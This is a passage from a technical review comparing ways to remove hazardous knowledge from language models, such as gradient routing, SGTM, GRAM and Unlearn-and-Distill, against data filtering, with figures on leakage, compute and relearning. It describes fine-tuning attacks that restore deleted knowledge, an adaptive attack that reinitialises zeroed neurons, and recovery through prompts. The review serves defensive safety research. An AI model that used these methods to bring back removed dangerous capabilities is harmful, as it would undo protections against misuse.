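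In the main example, 144 million Spanish tokens, or 20% of the total, were unlabelled. After deletion, the SGTM model's Spanish loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. A filtered model has a leakage of 100% by definition, because it learns from every missed token in the ordinary way. To leave as little Spanish behind as SGTM did, a filter would have had to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish text instead of 80%.

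Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% for the 64-million-parameter model as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. These figures probably understate the leakage somewhat, because part of the SGTM model's high Spanish loss could come from it being a weaker model in general. Its English loss is higher than that of the ordinary models it is compared with, even though they train on the same English data. Shilov and colleagues also left out the correction they used elsewhere for blanket suppression of Spanish words, to simplify the comparison between model sizes.

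They repeated the measurement on models with 8, 18, 34 and 64 million parameters, and leakage was consistently lower in the larger ones. They see this as a hopeful contrast with filtering, which may need better classifiers as models grow. But other changes in the experiment could also explain the trend. The amount of training data grew about eightfold along with the models, while the forget part stayed at 64 neurons and one attention head per block, so its share of each layer's neurons fell from an eighth in the smallest model to about 3% in the largest.

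Extrapolating from a model with 64 million parameters to a large commercial one with hundreds of billions would be a guess. A lower leakage percentage also doesn't guarantee less leaked knowledge, since larger models train on more text. If a developer's data contained a billion tokens of dangerous biology and the classifier missed 200 million of them, a leakage of 0.7% would have the same effect as training on 1.4 million of those tokens. Leakage would have to fall as fast as the data grows to keep that number constant, and a larger model may learn more from each token.

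### Errors that are not random

In all of these experiments, the researchers removed labels from documents at random. An unlabelled Spanish story looked just like a labelled one, so the forget weights already held the features needed to predict it. A real classifier, however, tends to miss documents that look different from those it was trained on, such as a laboratory method described in slang on a forum or a hazardous result in a paper on farming.

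Absorption is least likely to help with the unusual or disguised documents that labelling is likely to miss. In the two-weight model, an unusual forget example might have inputs (1, 0), which don't activate $w_2$. The weight $w_1$ would then have to learn the whole answer, as it does in DEMix. A network's features aren't usually that cleanly on or off, and a disguised document may still share enough vocabulary or ideas with the labelled ones for some absorption. But results with labels missing at random probably overstate the benefit.

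Shilov and colleagues also tested a second kind of mistake, in which the classifier wrongly flags harmless data. In the Spanish experiment, they varied both the share of Spanish that the classifier caught and the share of English that it wrongly flagged. SGTM forgot more Spanish than filtering did whenever the classifier missed any, and its advantage was largest when the classifier caught 40–80% of the Spanish. Filtering usually had the lower English loss, and its lead was largest when the classifier was accurate. The hazardous biology classifier, with 98% recall, is near the end of the range where filtering does best. But the errors were again random, and the small set of English stories that SGTM treated as definitely safe contained no mistakes.

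Cloud and colleagues have some evidence from labels that were narrow instead of randomly incomplete. In their virology test, biology loss was still 0.182 higher after the relearning attack, and 0.171 higher when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation. But all the papers were openly about biology. Their reinforcement-learning experiment is closer to a case where harmful data is disguised. An agent in a 5 × 5 grid had to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost, and the supervisor saw which one it had reached only in some episodes. The agent could see whether a square was supervised, and ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts under supervision and to seek nearby ones otherwise. With gradient routing and 5% supervision, deploying only the diamond expert worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much supervision. But chance again decided which squares were supervised.

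Of these experiments, only the Wikipedia one trained a language model with a real classifier's labels. The classifier's mistakes fall mostly on subjects close to biology, such as medicine. SGTM achieved a better trade-off than the weak filter, and the comparison is fair because both methods used the same biology labels. This is some evidence that localization can work despite labelling errors that aren't random.

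SGTM's advantage was small in absolute terms. Shilov and colleagues converted each model's final loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach it. On biology, this was about 4–5% of the baseline's compute for the two filters and about 1% for SGTM, so the classifier's mistakes had done filtering little harm. The 1% figure is rough, because the smallest model used to fit the conversion had trained with about 1.8% of the largest model's compute. Shilov and colleagues caution that a large model might learn far more from the few documents that escape a filter, which would make the difference between the methods matter more.

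The same classifier also labelled the test articles, which weakens the result further. The biology loss measures how well the model predicts articles labelled as biology, but doesn't directly measure whether the model learned the biology in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry, which the classifier missed. SGTM's retain class was also a random sample of everything not labelled biology, so about one in ten of the mislabelled articles trained the retain weights with the forget weights switched off. The forget weights couldn't absorb the biology in those articles, for the same reason that absorption fails in DEMix.

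Roland and colleagues say it is an open question how their method handles label errors that aren't random. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* contrasts the random label noise of earlier work with the systematic blind spots of its own monitors, but it studies behavior learned in fine-tuning. For knowledge from pretraining, a more direct test would leave unlabelled the hazardous documents that a real classifier scores as safest, instead of a random half, and then measure what the model knows about their contents after deletion.

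## How slowly do models relearn after the parameters are deleted?

Most of the tests with missing labels measured a model's loss right after deletion, but a developer who plans to publish the weights also needs to know how fast the model can relearn the topic. The standard is again how slowly a filtered model relearns. Attacks on localized models have used anywhere from two documents to 92 million tokens, and what each result means depends heavily on how much data the attack used.

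### Attacks with a handful of examples

The attacks on Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA) were the smallest. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned each story model on 64 stories about trees and recorded the lowest loss it reached at any point on other tree stories. This favours the attacker because it ignores any later overfitting. The training data had contained about 80,000 tree stories, so the attacker had less than 0.1% of them.

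When every tree story had a label, the ERA model's loss after the attack was higher than the RMU model's. But routing also makes a model worse at stories in general. To correct for this, Cloud and colleagues compared each model with its own loss before unlearning. By that measure, ERA only matched RMU, and a filtered model did better than both. This is disappointing because the 64 stories had undone most of RMU's effect, and because ERA has to be in place from the first step of pretraining, while a developer can apply RMU to a finished model.

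Applying RMU to the ERA model after deletion made it more resistant to relearning than either method alone. A likely reason is that RMU hides some of the knowledge that leaked into the kept neurons despite the routing.

The attack on the 0.7-billion-parameter virology model was even smaller. After the short repair on general web text, Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 20 steps on two papers from the WMDP biology set and again kept the lowest loss.

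The rise in biology loss shrank by about nine tenths, from 1.687 right after deletion to 0.182, compared with a rise of 0.032 on general text. The geometric average probability of the correct next token was then 17% below its original value on the biology papers and 3% below on general text.

The size of the remaining 0.182 gap is hard to judge because Cloud and colleagues report these losses without a filtered model or an RMU model for comparison. If a model never trained on the biology papers also ended up about 0.18 worse after the same attack, that would mean deletion worked as well as filtering. A gap of 0.6 for that model would mean most of the knowledge survived deletion.

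### Relearning biology on the Wikipedia model

The attack on the Wikipedia model was much larger. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on an equal mix of biology and other articles, with about 260,000 biology tokens in each step, until the biology loss fell to that of the unfiltered baseline. This took 50 steps for the RMU model, 325 for the weakly filtered model, and 350 for both the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model. The 350 steps amount to 92 million biology tokens. For the first 150 steps, the SGTM model's biology loss stayed above the strictly filtered model's.

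All the step counts are multiples of 25, so the researchers may have measured the loss only every 25 steps. If so, the difference between SGTM and the weak filter could be a single measurement interval. The gap between SGTM and RMU is far larger than that, but it depends on one version of RMU. That version ran for 250 steps with batches of four and changed only MLP weights in three of the model's sixteen layers. A method that changes more of the model, such as UNDO, would have been a stronger baseline.

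A model that is worse overall may also relearn biology more slowly, and SGTM had a higher loss on general topics than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues tested this explanation in an appendix by repeating the attack on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen because their loss on general topics was slightly above that of the finished SGTM model. The checkpoints were from step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict filter.

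SGTM now reached the baseline in about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps. General weakness therefore doesn't explain why SGTM relearned so much more slowly than RMU. However, SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, before the two curves joined. Shilov and colleagues suggest that training had removed some of the biology only superficially, so the attack quickly restored it.

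The default SGTM model may also relearn slowly partly because it had learned little biology even before deletion, which makes it similar to a filtered model that never knew the subject. The looser version learned biology fairly well before deletion, so it would better test whether deleting weights removes knowledge the model once had. Shilov and colleagues report no relearning attack on that version. For the attack on the default model, they give no learning rate and don't mention trying several, although Deeb and Roger's experience with RepNoise showed how much the choice of learning rate can matter.

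### A small dataset used many times

Roland and colleagues gave their attacker much less data but allowed more passes over it. For the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, the attack used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the training data of each forgotten domain, which is about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of the baseline's training data in that domain. They fine-tuned for up to 200 passes at a quarter of the highest learning rate used in pretraining, and stopped when the loss on held-out text no longer improved. They then converted the best loss into a compute ratio. They describe this adversary as limited, and expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly recover the domain even from a filtered model.

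GRAM and LoRA both resisted the attack about as well as filtering did. The attack removed most of MaxEnt's effect, even though Roland and colleagues had tuned its learning rate and retain weight separately for each of the five configurations. The exact scores come from the smaller model trained on children's stories, where the attack ran for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each forgotten topic. The table gives compute ratios on those topics. The table's "separate copies" method trains a base model on general stories and then fine-tunes a full copy of it for each topic.

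| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Separate copies | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The scores for GRAM and filtering both rose by 0.09. MaxEnt's rose by 0.14 and ended within its margin of error of the baseline, so the attack undid practically all of the unlearning. LoRA and the separate copies scored below filtering after the attack, but they had also learned general stories less well, so their lower scores aren't clear evidence of better removal.

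How well GRAM resists relearning depends on how often the core learns from sensitive text. In the stories model, with an auxiliary spread of zero, the forgotten topics had a compute ratio of 0.78 after the attack. With a spread of 1, which made every sensitive batch update the core, the ratio was 0.97, about as bad as MaxEnt. The 800-million-parameter model used a spread of 0.5. Raising core robustness from 0 to 1 had a smaller effect, lowering the ratio from 0.90 to 0.83.

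Adding more removable topics also weakened the defence somewhat. Across models with 4 to 20 removable story topics, forgotten topics scored between 0.71 and 0.84 after the attack, with higher scores in models with more topics. Retained topics scored about 0.90 throughout. At 20 topics, at most a few hundred children's stories brought a forgotten topic most of the way to the level of a retained one.

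### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues also studied how the results change with scale, over a wider range than any other work on localized models. They trained models of seven sizes and increased the training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, following Chinchilla scaling, a common rule for using compute efficiently. Each sensitive domain stayed at 0.25% of the general data. In every model they kept virology and treated cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp as forgotten, so the trend does not cover removing virology.

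The filtered models' compute ratio on the forgotten domains fell as the models grew, while their performance on general text and virology stayed roughly steady. GRAM and LoRA closely matched filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model improves on any kind of text mainly by learning ordinary English, which it can learn just as well from general data. A larger model, they suggest, has already learned English, so more of its further improvement on cybersecurity papers comes from learning about cybersecurity, which a filtered model can't do.

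The scores after the attack also improved. They were well above the pre-attack scores in small models and nearly equal to them in large ones. However, the attacker had the same half a million tokens at every model size, while the amount of domain text used to train the baseline grew about a hundredfold. The shares below are calculated from the training settings.

| Parameters | Tokens per sensitive domain | Attack data as a share |
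|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 100 million | 5.3 million | 10% |
| 200 million | 10 million | 5% |
| 400 million | 20 million | 2.6% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 101 million | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 249 million | 0.2% |

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that they expected the two scores to converge for this reason. A fixed budget is realistic for an attacker who has one small collection of papers, because the size of the collection doesn't depend on the model. Results with a fixed budget don't show whether larger models are harder to attack when the attacker has a good part of the field's literature. Keeping the share at 22% would have taken about 54 million tokens at the largest model size. The fall in the scores before the attack is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the attack budget, though there was only one training run at each of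 the two largest sizes.

The compute ratio also compares each model with an unfiltered model of the same size, and larger models generally perform better. Suppose an unfiltered model with 50 million parameters has a loss of 3.20 on cybersecurity papers, and one with 5 billion has a loss of 2.40 (both losses are invented). After removal, the small model has a compute ratio of 0.7 and the large one 0.3. On the power-law curve from the earlier example, their losses would be about 3.27 and 2.58. The large model has forgotten much more by this measure, yet it still predicts cybersecurity papers far better than the small model did before removal. The risk of misuse depends more on a model's absolute ability than on the ratio, so the risk can grow even as the ratio falls.

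At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology, the domain it kept, jumped above the trend for a reason that has little to do with forgetting. In the smaller GRAM runs, the training code added together gradients from different kinds of batch, which weakens what the modules learn, and Roland and colleagues compensated by showing the model sensitive text three or four times as often. At the largest size, they kept the gradients separate but still showed the sensitive text that often. In a single check at 200 million parameters, separating the gradients raised the score on retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the score on forgotten ones (0.70 against 0.69).

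### Harry Potter and the removable experts

The relearning test for NULLs used the model in which the seven Harry Potter books counted as one source. Ghosal and colleagues report that, with the books' sinks switched off, this model resisted both attempts to extract the text and a relearning attack that reversed gradient-based unlearning in fewer than 10 steps.

Ten steps is a low bar, and so is outlasting ordinary unlearning, since Łucki and colleagues recovered almost all of an RMU model's biology score by fine-tuning on five examples. A model trained without the books is a more informative comparison, as it was for the other localized models. The result is relevant to published weights only if the developer has set the sinks to zero.

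The boldest claim about later training is for REX, the mixture-of-experts method from October 2026. Jin and colleagues compared it with nine unlearning methods on Qwen3.5 and trained every model on 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning data. The original model scored 83.2% on WMDP biology.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
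| RMU, the best of the nine | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
| REX | 32.4% | 42.8% | 20% |

The comparison favours REX, however, because its hazardous experts were back in the model during the fine-tuning and could absorb what the model was learning. A developer could reasonably train a model further this way before releasing it, but this doesn't test an attack on the released model. Jin and colleagues cite the routine fine-tuning of open models after release as one reason for developing REX, so a test that matches their aim would start from the version without the experts.

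The paper's figures suggest that in such a test, an attacker who undid only the final RMU cleanup would bring the score back from 32.4% to around 63%, even without recovering anything the deleted experts held. Ordinary fine-tuning already raises the score by about 10 points, a third of the cleanup's effect.

### How large were the attacks?

One way to compare attacks is by how much of the original forget data the attacker had. The table makes this comparison for ERA, SGTM, GRAM and UNDO. Of the two UNDO attacks, the one on the Korean model used more tokens.

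| Model | Forget data in the original training | Forget data in the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA, children's stories | about 80,000 stories | 64 stories | 0.08% |
| ERA, virology | about 12,000 papers | 2 papers | 0.02% |
| SGTM, Wikipedia biology | 137 million tokens | 92 million tokens | about 67% |
| GRAM, 800 million parameters | 40 million tokens | 0.5 million tokens | 1.3% |
| UNDO, Korean | 1 billion tokens | 8 million tokens | 0.8% |

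The virology row assumes that half of the WMDP biology forget set means half of its 24,453 papers. SGTM's share is also approximate. Shilov and colleagues report training the model on 3.7 billion tokens, of which 3.7% were biology. But the settings they list, 9,689 steps of 512 sequences with 1,024 tokens each, give 5.1 billion tokens, and they don't explain the difference. If 3.7% of the larger total was biology, the attack used about 49% of the biology tokens.

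The table does not rank the methods, or even the attacks, because its token counts measure different things. For SGTM, Shilov and colleagues trained until the biology loss had fully recovered, which took 92 million tokens, and a better defence would have raised that number. For GRAM, Roland and colleagues set a limit of half a million tokens in advance, so a better defence would have changed the score but not the limit. With GRAM's limit and a single pass over the data, the attack on SGTM would have ended after two steps.

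Repeating a small dataset can add up to a lot of training. Two hundred passes over roughly half a million tokens is about 105 million tokens, more than SGTM's attacker used, though most runs were probably shorter because of early stopping. The number of different documents limits how many new facts an attacker can teach the model, while the total amount of training limits how far the weights can move. An attack may therefore need very few documents to recover knowledge the model still has, but teaching a filtered model a subject takes many.

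The experiments also differ in what counted as recovery and in how hard the attackers tried. Lee and colleagues searched ten learning rates for their UNDO attack, while GRAM's attack used one at each model size. Half of the text in SGTM's attack was not about biology, which helps the model keep its other abilities but devotes less of each training step to relearning biology. Some subjects are also easier to relearn than others. Korean has its own script and vocabulary, while a lot of biology also appears in articles on medicine.

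The safest comparisons are therefore between models that faced the same attack. On Wikipedia, SGTM took as long to relearn as strict filtering, and on the stories, GRAM's score rose as much as filtering's. All the attacks in the table used less forget text than the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on, so even the favourable comparisons leave out larger attacks that a determined attacker could run.

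### Who ran the attacks

In all of these experiments, the people who developed the method also ran the attack on it. Four of the methods also share a researcher, Alex Cloud, who worked on ERA, SGTM and GRAM and was one of Lee's co-authors on UNDO. NULLs and REX came from separate groups, at Carnegie Mellon University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

This doesn't make the results wrong, and Shilov and colleagues, to their credit, included an appendix that weakened their own main comparison. But outside tests are still needed, because several earlier unlearning methods looked robust until other researchers fine-tuned the models with different data, more learning rates or longer runs. It is not known whether an independent group has attacked any of the localized models.

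The attacks on ERA, SGTM and GRAM were also plain fine-tuning, not adapted to the defence. Sondej and colleagues did test their method, RepSelect, against an adapted attack, which targeted the directions RepSelect had edited. An obvious similar attack on a localized model would be to restore the missing parameters before fine-tuning.

After training, SGTM sets the forget neurons' weights to zero on both the input side ($W_1$) and the output side ($W_2$). The gradient for $W_2$ is $\delta h^\top$, and the hidden value $h$ of a zeroed neuron is 0 for the usual choices of $\sigma$. The gradient for $W_1$ contains $W_2^\top \delta$, which is also 0. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore never changes these neurons, and the attacker has to fit all the biology into the remaining weights. An attacker who knew this could first give the zeroed neurons small random weights, which would let them learn again.

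The extra capacity alone would hardly help, since SGTM's forget neurons were only 64 of the 4,096 in each layer. But the rest of the network trained alongside the deleted parameters, which might help. In SGTM, the kept weights worked together with the forget neurons on all the unlabelled text, and in GRAM the core learned from about half of the sensitive batches with the relevant module switched on. The core may have learned to supply that module with useful inputs, in which case a new module in the same place could learn the topic faster than a filtered model would. Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Roland and colleagues report trying this. The experiment would need no new pretraining run, only the finished models, a fresh module for each and the same attack data. A filtered model given a fresh module would serve as the control.

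## What do these methods cost in compute, labels and lost performance?

Each method needs extra compute, needs labelled data or reduces the model's general ability, and the papers measure these effects differently. Lee and colleagues count training steps relative to a filtered run, Shilov and colleagues convert losses into compute, and Roland and colleagues count whole training runs. On the common scale used here, an ordinary pretraining run on all the data takes 100 units of compute.

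### Before or after pretraining

The compute required depends on when the developer decides to remove the knowledge. If they decide before pretraining, they can filter the data and train once, which takes 100 units of compute. If they have already trained an unfiltered model, training a filtered replacement takes about 100 more.

UNDO applies to the second case. At its strongest settings, it matched the robustness of a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the retraining compute. UNDO starts from the original model's weights, so the total also includes the original run. If the original and filtered runs each take 100 units of compute, UNDO brings the total to 160–180 units, compared with 200 for the original run plus filtered retraining and 100 for filtering from the start. In the Korean experiment the runs were not equal, since the filtered model trained on half as many tokens.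 They would be nearly equal for dangerous biology, which is a small share of web text.

These figures are step counts, and a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one. Shilov and colleagues use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per training token. By convention, two of these are for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Distillation adds a forward pass by the teacher, which brings the total to eight operations, a third more, if the teacher is as large as the student. The last column adds the teacher's forward pass to the published figures.

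| Route from a finished model | Extra units, counting steps | Extra units, with the teacher's passes |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on filtered data | 100 | 100 |
| Unlearn-and-Distill | 100 | 133 |
| UNDO, matching the filtered model | 60–80 | 80–107 |
| UNDO, with half of that robustness | 30 | 40 |

By this estimate, the strongest version of UNDO uses at most a fifth less compute than filtered retraining, and possibly no less. Its remaining advantage is that it needs far fewer labels.

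Companies often distill a large model into a smaller one that takes less compute to run. If a developer already planned to do this, unlearning the teacher first adds almost no compute. In Lee and colleagues' small models, the unlearning took between 10 and 500 steps.

The student has to start from random weights. The oracle-matching experiment suggests that most of the benefit disappears if the developer starts from a small model already pretrained on unfiltered text. The students in Lee and colleagues' main experiments also had the same architecture as their teachers, so the usual commercial case, a smaller student, is still mostly untested.

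### The penalty for localizing

SGTM and GRAM must be in place from the first step of pretraining, so a developer with a finished model would need a second full run to use either one. Planning ahead avoids the second run, but the single run carries a penalty.

For SGTM, Shilov and colleagues measured the penalty on the Wikipedia model. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 million to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve for each group of topics:

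$$\ell = \alpha\, C^{-\beta}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and α and β are fitted constants unrelated to UNDO's α and β. Solving for $C$ converts loss to compute, the same conversion used for biology. SGTM's loss on general topics corresponded to about 95% of the baseline's compute.

The paper gives this penalty as 5% in the main results and 6% in the introduction, and its appendix on compute contains both figures. Both refer to the same chart, and Shilov and colleagues don't explain the difference. Rounding could account for it. If an ordinary model needed 5.3% less compute to do as well as SGTM, SGTM would have to train for 1 / 0.947 = 1.056 times as long to match the ordinary model, a slowdown of 6%. The introduction does describe the 6% as a slowdown, but the appendix uses both numbers for the penalty itself, so one of them may be left over from an earlier draft.

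The difference between a 5% and a 6% compute penalty is too small to matter. With a hypothetical β of 0.1, they would correspond to losses 0.51% and 0.62% above the baseline's. The conversion from loss to compute is probably not precise enough to separate them. On general topics, for example, the weakly filtered model did as well as an ordinary model with 10% more compute, but leaving out the biology articles frees only 3.7% of the tokens, enough for about 4% more of everything else.

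It is fairer to compare SGTM with filtering, since a developer who can use one can use the other. Filtering frees training steps for other text, while SGTM uses those steps on knowledge that the developer will delete. The strict filter's gain over the unfiltered baseline was equivalent to 15% more compute, so SGTM was behind the two filters by roughly 14% and 17%.

The evidence for it is stronger in subjects close to biology. The table shows the compute penalty relative to the unfiltered baseline, with negative numbers indicating gains.

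| Wikipedia model | General topics | Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% |
| SGTM | 5% or 6% | 38% |

Some of the weak filter's 7% is unavoidable, because biology articles teach a model things that help with medicine. The strict filter's 67% comes from removing whole neighbouring subjects to catch the biology in them. SGTM's figure is a little over half that.

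The looser version of SGTM, which lets biology articles update the embeddings and some of the output weights, had a smaller penalty for a developer who also wants the full model. Before deletion, its penalty was 3% on the related subjects, and it did 1% better than the baseline on general topics.

### One run or five

Roland and colleagues claim a compute saving for GRAM, which comes from not needing a separate run for each version. Filtering takes 100 units per version, or 500 for the five versions in their experiments, while GRAM takes about 100 in total however many versions there are. For $n$ versions, GRAM therefore reduces compute by a factor of about $n$.

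With one version, $n$ is 1 and there is no saving. A developer who wants only a public model without virology can filter out the virology papers and train once. Filtering needs no special training code and removes everything the papers would have taught, which GRAM only approximates. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort, and that developers may prefer to avoid the complexity. A developer might still choose routing because the labels may be incomplete, which hurts filtering much more, or because they may want other versions later. The article *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* rests partly on these two points.

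In GRAM's 800-million-parameter model, each module has about 49 million parameters, and one module joins the core on a fifth of the general batches. By these numbers the modules add a little over 1% to the compute of the run, which is small enough that Roland and colleagues treat it as equal to the baseline's.

The methods differ more when a company stores and serves the models. Five filtered models have five times the parameters of one. MaxEnt needs only one pretraining run, but it also produces a full model for each version because the developer has to unlearn each copy separately. GRAM with all four modules has roughly a billion parameters, about 25% more than the baseline, and with one module on it uses about 6% more than the baseline. Separate models are also wasteful when some have few users, since a company has to keep each one available for occasional requests.

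LoRA add-ons give the same fivefold saving, so GRAM has no advantage over LoRA in training compute. Roland and colleagues limited the combined compute of the base run and the fine-tuning of all the add-ons to that of one baseline run. During fine-tuning, they mixed general text with the sensitive text (rehearsal) so that the model would keep its other abilities.

If a developer wants both a public model and a full model, the original run now counts toward the total, because it produces the full model. UNDO then takes 160–180 units for the pair by step count, filtering takes 200, and GRAM takes about 100.

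### What has to be labelled

Lee and colleagues report using labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, but the settings they list suggest that the share may have been somewhat larger. In the language experiments, 100 steps with four passages each, at up to 2,048 tokens per passage, come to as much as 0.8 million tokens, or 0.04% of the two-billion-token corpus.

Filtering and routing need a label for every document, or at least a decision to leave it unlabelled. People label a small sample and train a classifier on it to label the rest. The classifier's mistakes are a more serious problem than the compute it uses. A classifier with 1% as many parameters as the model needs only a forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. Classifying the whole corpus therefore takes 0.01 × 2 / 6, or about 0.3% of the compute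 used to train the model.

Shilov and colleagues connect the biology classifier's 44% precision (at 98% recall) to the removal of over 8% of the training data. But O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter removed 8.42% on its own. If that filter also had 44% precision, about 4.7% of all documents in the corpus were harmless but filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so losing these documents reduced the variety of the training text but required no extra compute.

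Filtering can also require retraining from scratch and still leave much of the harmful capability in place. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and pretrained models from scratch without it. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, and the models kept their beneficial capabilities. This probably means that about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy remained.

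Routing doesn't preserve what a model learns from harmless documents that a classifier flags by mistake. SGTM trains on them but updates only the forget weights, which are then deleted. NULLs needs no topic labels and causes no measurable loss of general ability, but it works only for sources defined before training.

The compute needed to fix a mistake also depends on when the developer finds it. If a developer finds after pretraining that the filter missed an important group of documents, correcting it takes another 100 units of compute. The same is true of SGTM and GRAM. With Unlearn-and-Distill, the developer can redo the unlearning as often as necessary with almost no compute before distillation, but fixing a mistake found after distillation again takes a lot of compute.

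### The methods side by side

The table puts the costs of producing one restricted model in the same units.

| Method | When | Extra compute | Labels | General ability lost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | None, or 100 units if an unfiltered model already exists | Every document | None on general topics, 7–67% of compute on related ones (Wikipedia) | 6.9 billion parameters |
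| Unlearn-and-Distill | After pretraining | 100–133 units, or almost none if distillation was planned | About 0.01% | Whatever the teacher lost, plus any shortfall in the student | 300 million |
| UNDO | After pretraining | 60–107 units at full strength | About 0.01% | Up to 5% below the teacher, and 4.88% on MMLU in the Gemma test | Over 2 billion |
| SGTM | Before pretraining | 5–6 units to catch up with the baseline | Every document, though it tolerates misses | 5–6% of compute on general topics if it doesn't catch up, 38% on related ones | 254 million |
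| GRAM | Before pretraining | About 1 unit | Every document, though it tolerates misses | Slight | 5 billion |

In some rows, the other figures come from smaller models than the largest one listed. UNDO's 60–80% comes from models with 100 million and 300 million parameters, and the Gemma test used much lighter damage. GRAM's result with missing labels comes from a 400-million-parameter model. Nobody has measured any of these penalties on a model as large as the leading commercial ones.

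### The dispute over cheaper routes

When Lee and colleagues' team presented the work on an online forum, readers questioned both whether unlearning was necessary and whether UNDO was worth its compute. The first objection is that an RMU teacher, which produces noise on text that looks harmful and roughly the original predictions otherwise, is in effect a hidden classifier. A developer could do the same filtering openly:

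1. Label a small amount of data.
2. Train a classifier on it.
3. Run the classifier over the distillation text. Where a token looks harmful, skip it or make the target noise, and otherwise use the original model's probabilities.

The classifier could be a small extra output on the teacher, which already processes the text, so it would add very little compute and need no more labels than unlearning does. The same critic suggested applying the unlearning loss to harmful text during pretraining, which would avoid distillation, but one of the researchers recalled that this disrupts learning in general.

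The team replied that knowledge can leak through harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two places, and a developer wants the model to forget one of them. The developer removes every sentence that mentions that place but keeps one that names the other. When the teacher predicts the next word after "the data centre is in", it gives a high probability to both places, so the student learns both.

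The team's early experiments partly support this. When the teacher still had the capability, removing the forget text from the distillation data worked for Korean and English but failed for children's stories, where the forget and retain text are alike. Skipping flagged documents is therefore not a safe substitute for changing the teacher. But a student distilled from an unlearned teacher that had lost its ability to tell stories about trees also relearned quickly, so both approaches failed on closely related text in these experiments.

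Neither experiment tests the critic's stronger claim, that an RMU teacher leaks just as much as the original model wherever it doesn't produce noise. If that is true, unlearning with RMU gives no protection that a classifier wouldn't. The critic gave the claim about a 60% chance of being right. The team expected the small differences on harmless text to matter, but said they hadn't run the experiment.

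In its second reply, the team argued that unlearning needs labels for about 0.01% of the data, while filtering needs them for all of it. The critic had the stronger argument, because this compares examples chosen by people with labels produced by a machine. A classifier could learn from the same 0.01% and then label the rest. It might make mistakes, but the unlearned teacher also has to recognize harmful text it never saw during unlearning.

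The third reply was that unlearning lets a developer see the harmful behavior and keep working until it stops, whereas a developer can't know a filter's effect until the new model has finished training. The critic answered that a shallowly unlearned model can stop helping with weapons and still predict the relevant papers well, and that the student learns from those predictions. The evidence favours the critic here. Suppression can lower a test score without changing much else, so a developer would have to check the teacher's predictions on pretraining text, which is about as much work as checking a classifier.

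The critic also objected that 30% of the filtered model's compute was a lot to use for half its robustness, when one might have hoped for nearly full robustness at 1%. At 50% of the compute, the critic argued, UNDO would use nearly as much as ordinary distillation from an unlearned model, be less robust and add risk to an expensive run.

The team didn't dispute the measurement. They replied that no such trade-off had existed before and that the attack was severe, since it brought even the filtered model to 50% accuracy on multiplication and division. They also expected companies to distill more efficiently, so they treated the percentages as a comparison between noise levels, not a forecast. The critic later conceded that a run at 10% of the compute could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

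That forecast depends on how much training distillation needs. Full distillation took as much training as pretraining had, while a common expectation is closer to a tenth. If a tenth were achievable, Unlearn-and-Distill would take about 10 units and UNDO perhaps 6 to 8. A member of the team offered two untested guesses about why distillation took so long. They had kept the temperature at 1, and a higher temperature might speed up distillation by flattening the teacher's probabilities so less likely tokens count for more. They may also have stopped pretraining too early, which would make distillation look slow by comparison.

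The only evidence from a very small budget is the Gemma-2-2B experiment. Each UNDO run took about seven hours on one H200 chip and performed roughly as well as other methods overall, which supports the critics on uniform damage. A selective edit such as RepSelect takes only minutes, but its robustness can't be compared with UNDO's half for 30 units because there is no filtered model to measure it against.

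## What can still be recovered when relearning is slow?

A relearning attack changes the model's weights, but a user may be able to get the same help without changing them, by putting the missing information in the prompt or getting the model to work it out. Neither deleting parameters nor filtering the training data prevents this. How much it matters depends on who holds the complete model and how much of a dangerous task requires the removed knowledge.

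### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Language models can pick up a fact or a task from their prompt and use it straight away, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argued that this makes unlearning insufficient for controlling what a model will do. They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which build on them. In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes tigers from a model perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can bring tigers back with a one-sentence definition. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat{M}$ the unlearned one and $\hat{X}$ the forbidden material, then their claim is that with a suitable prompt

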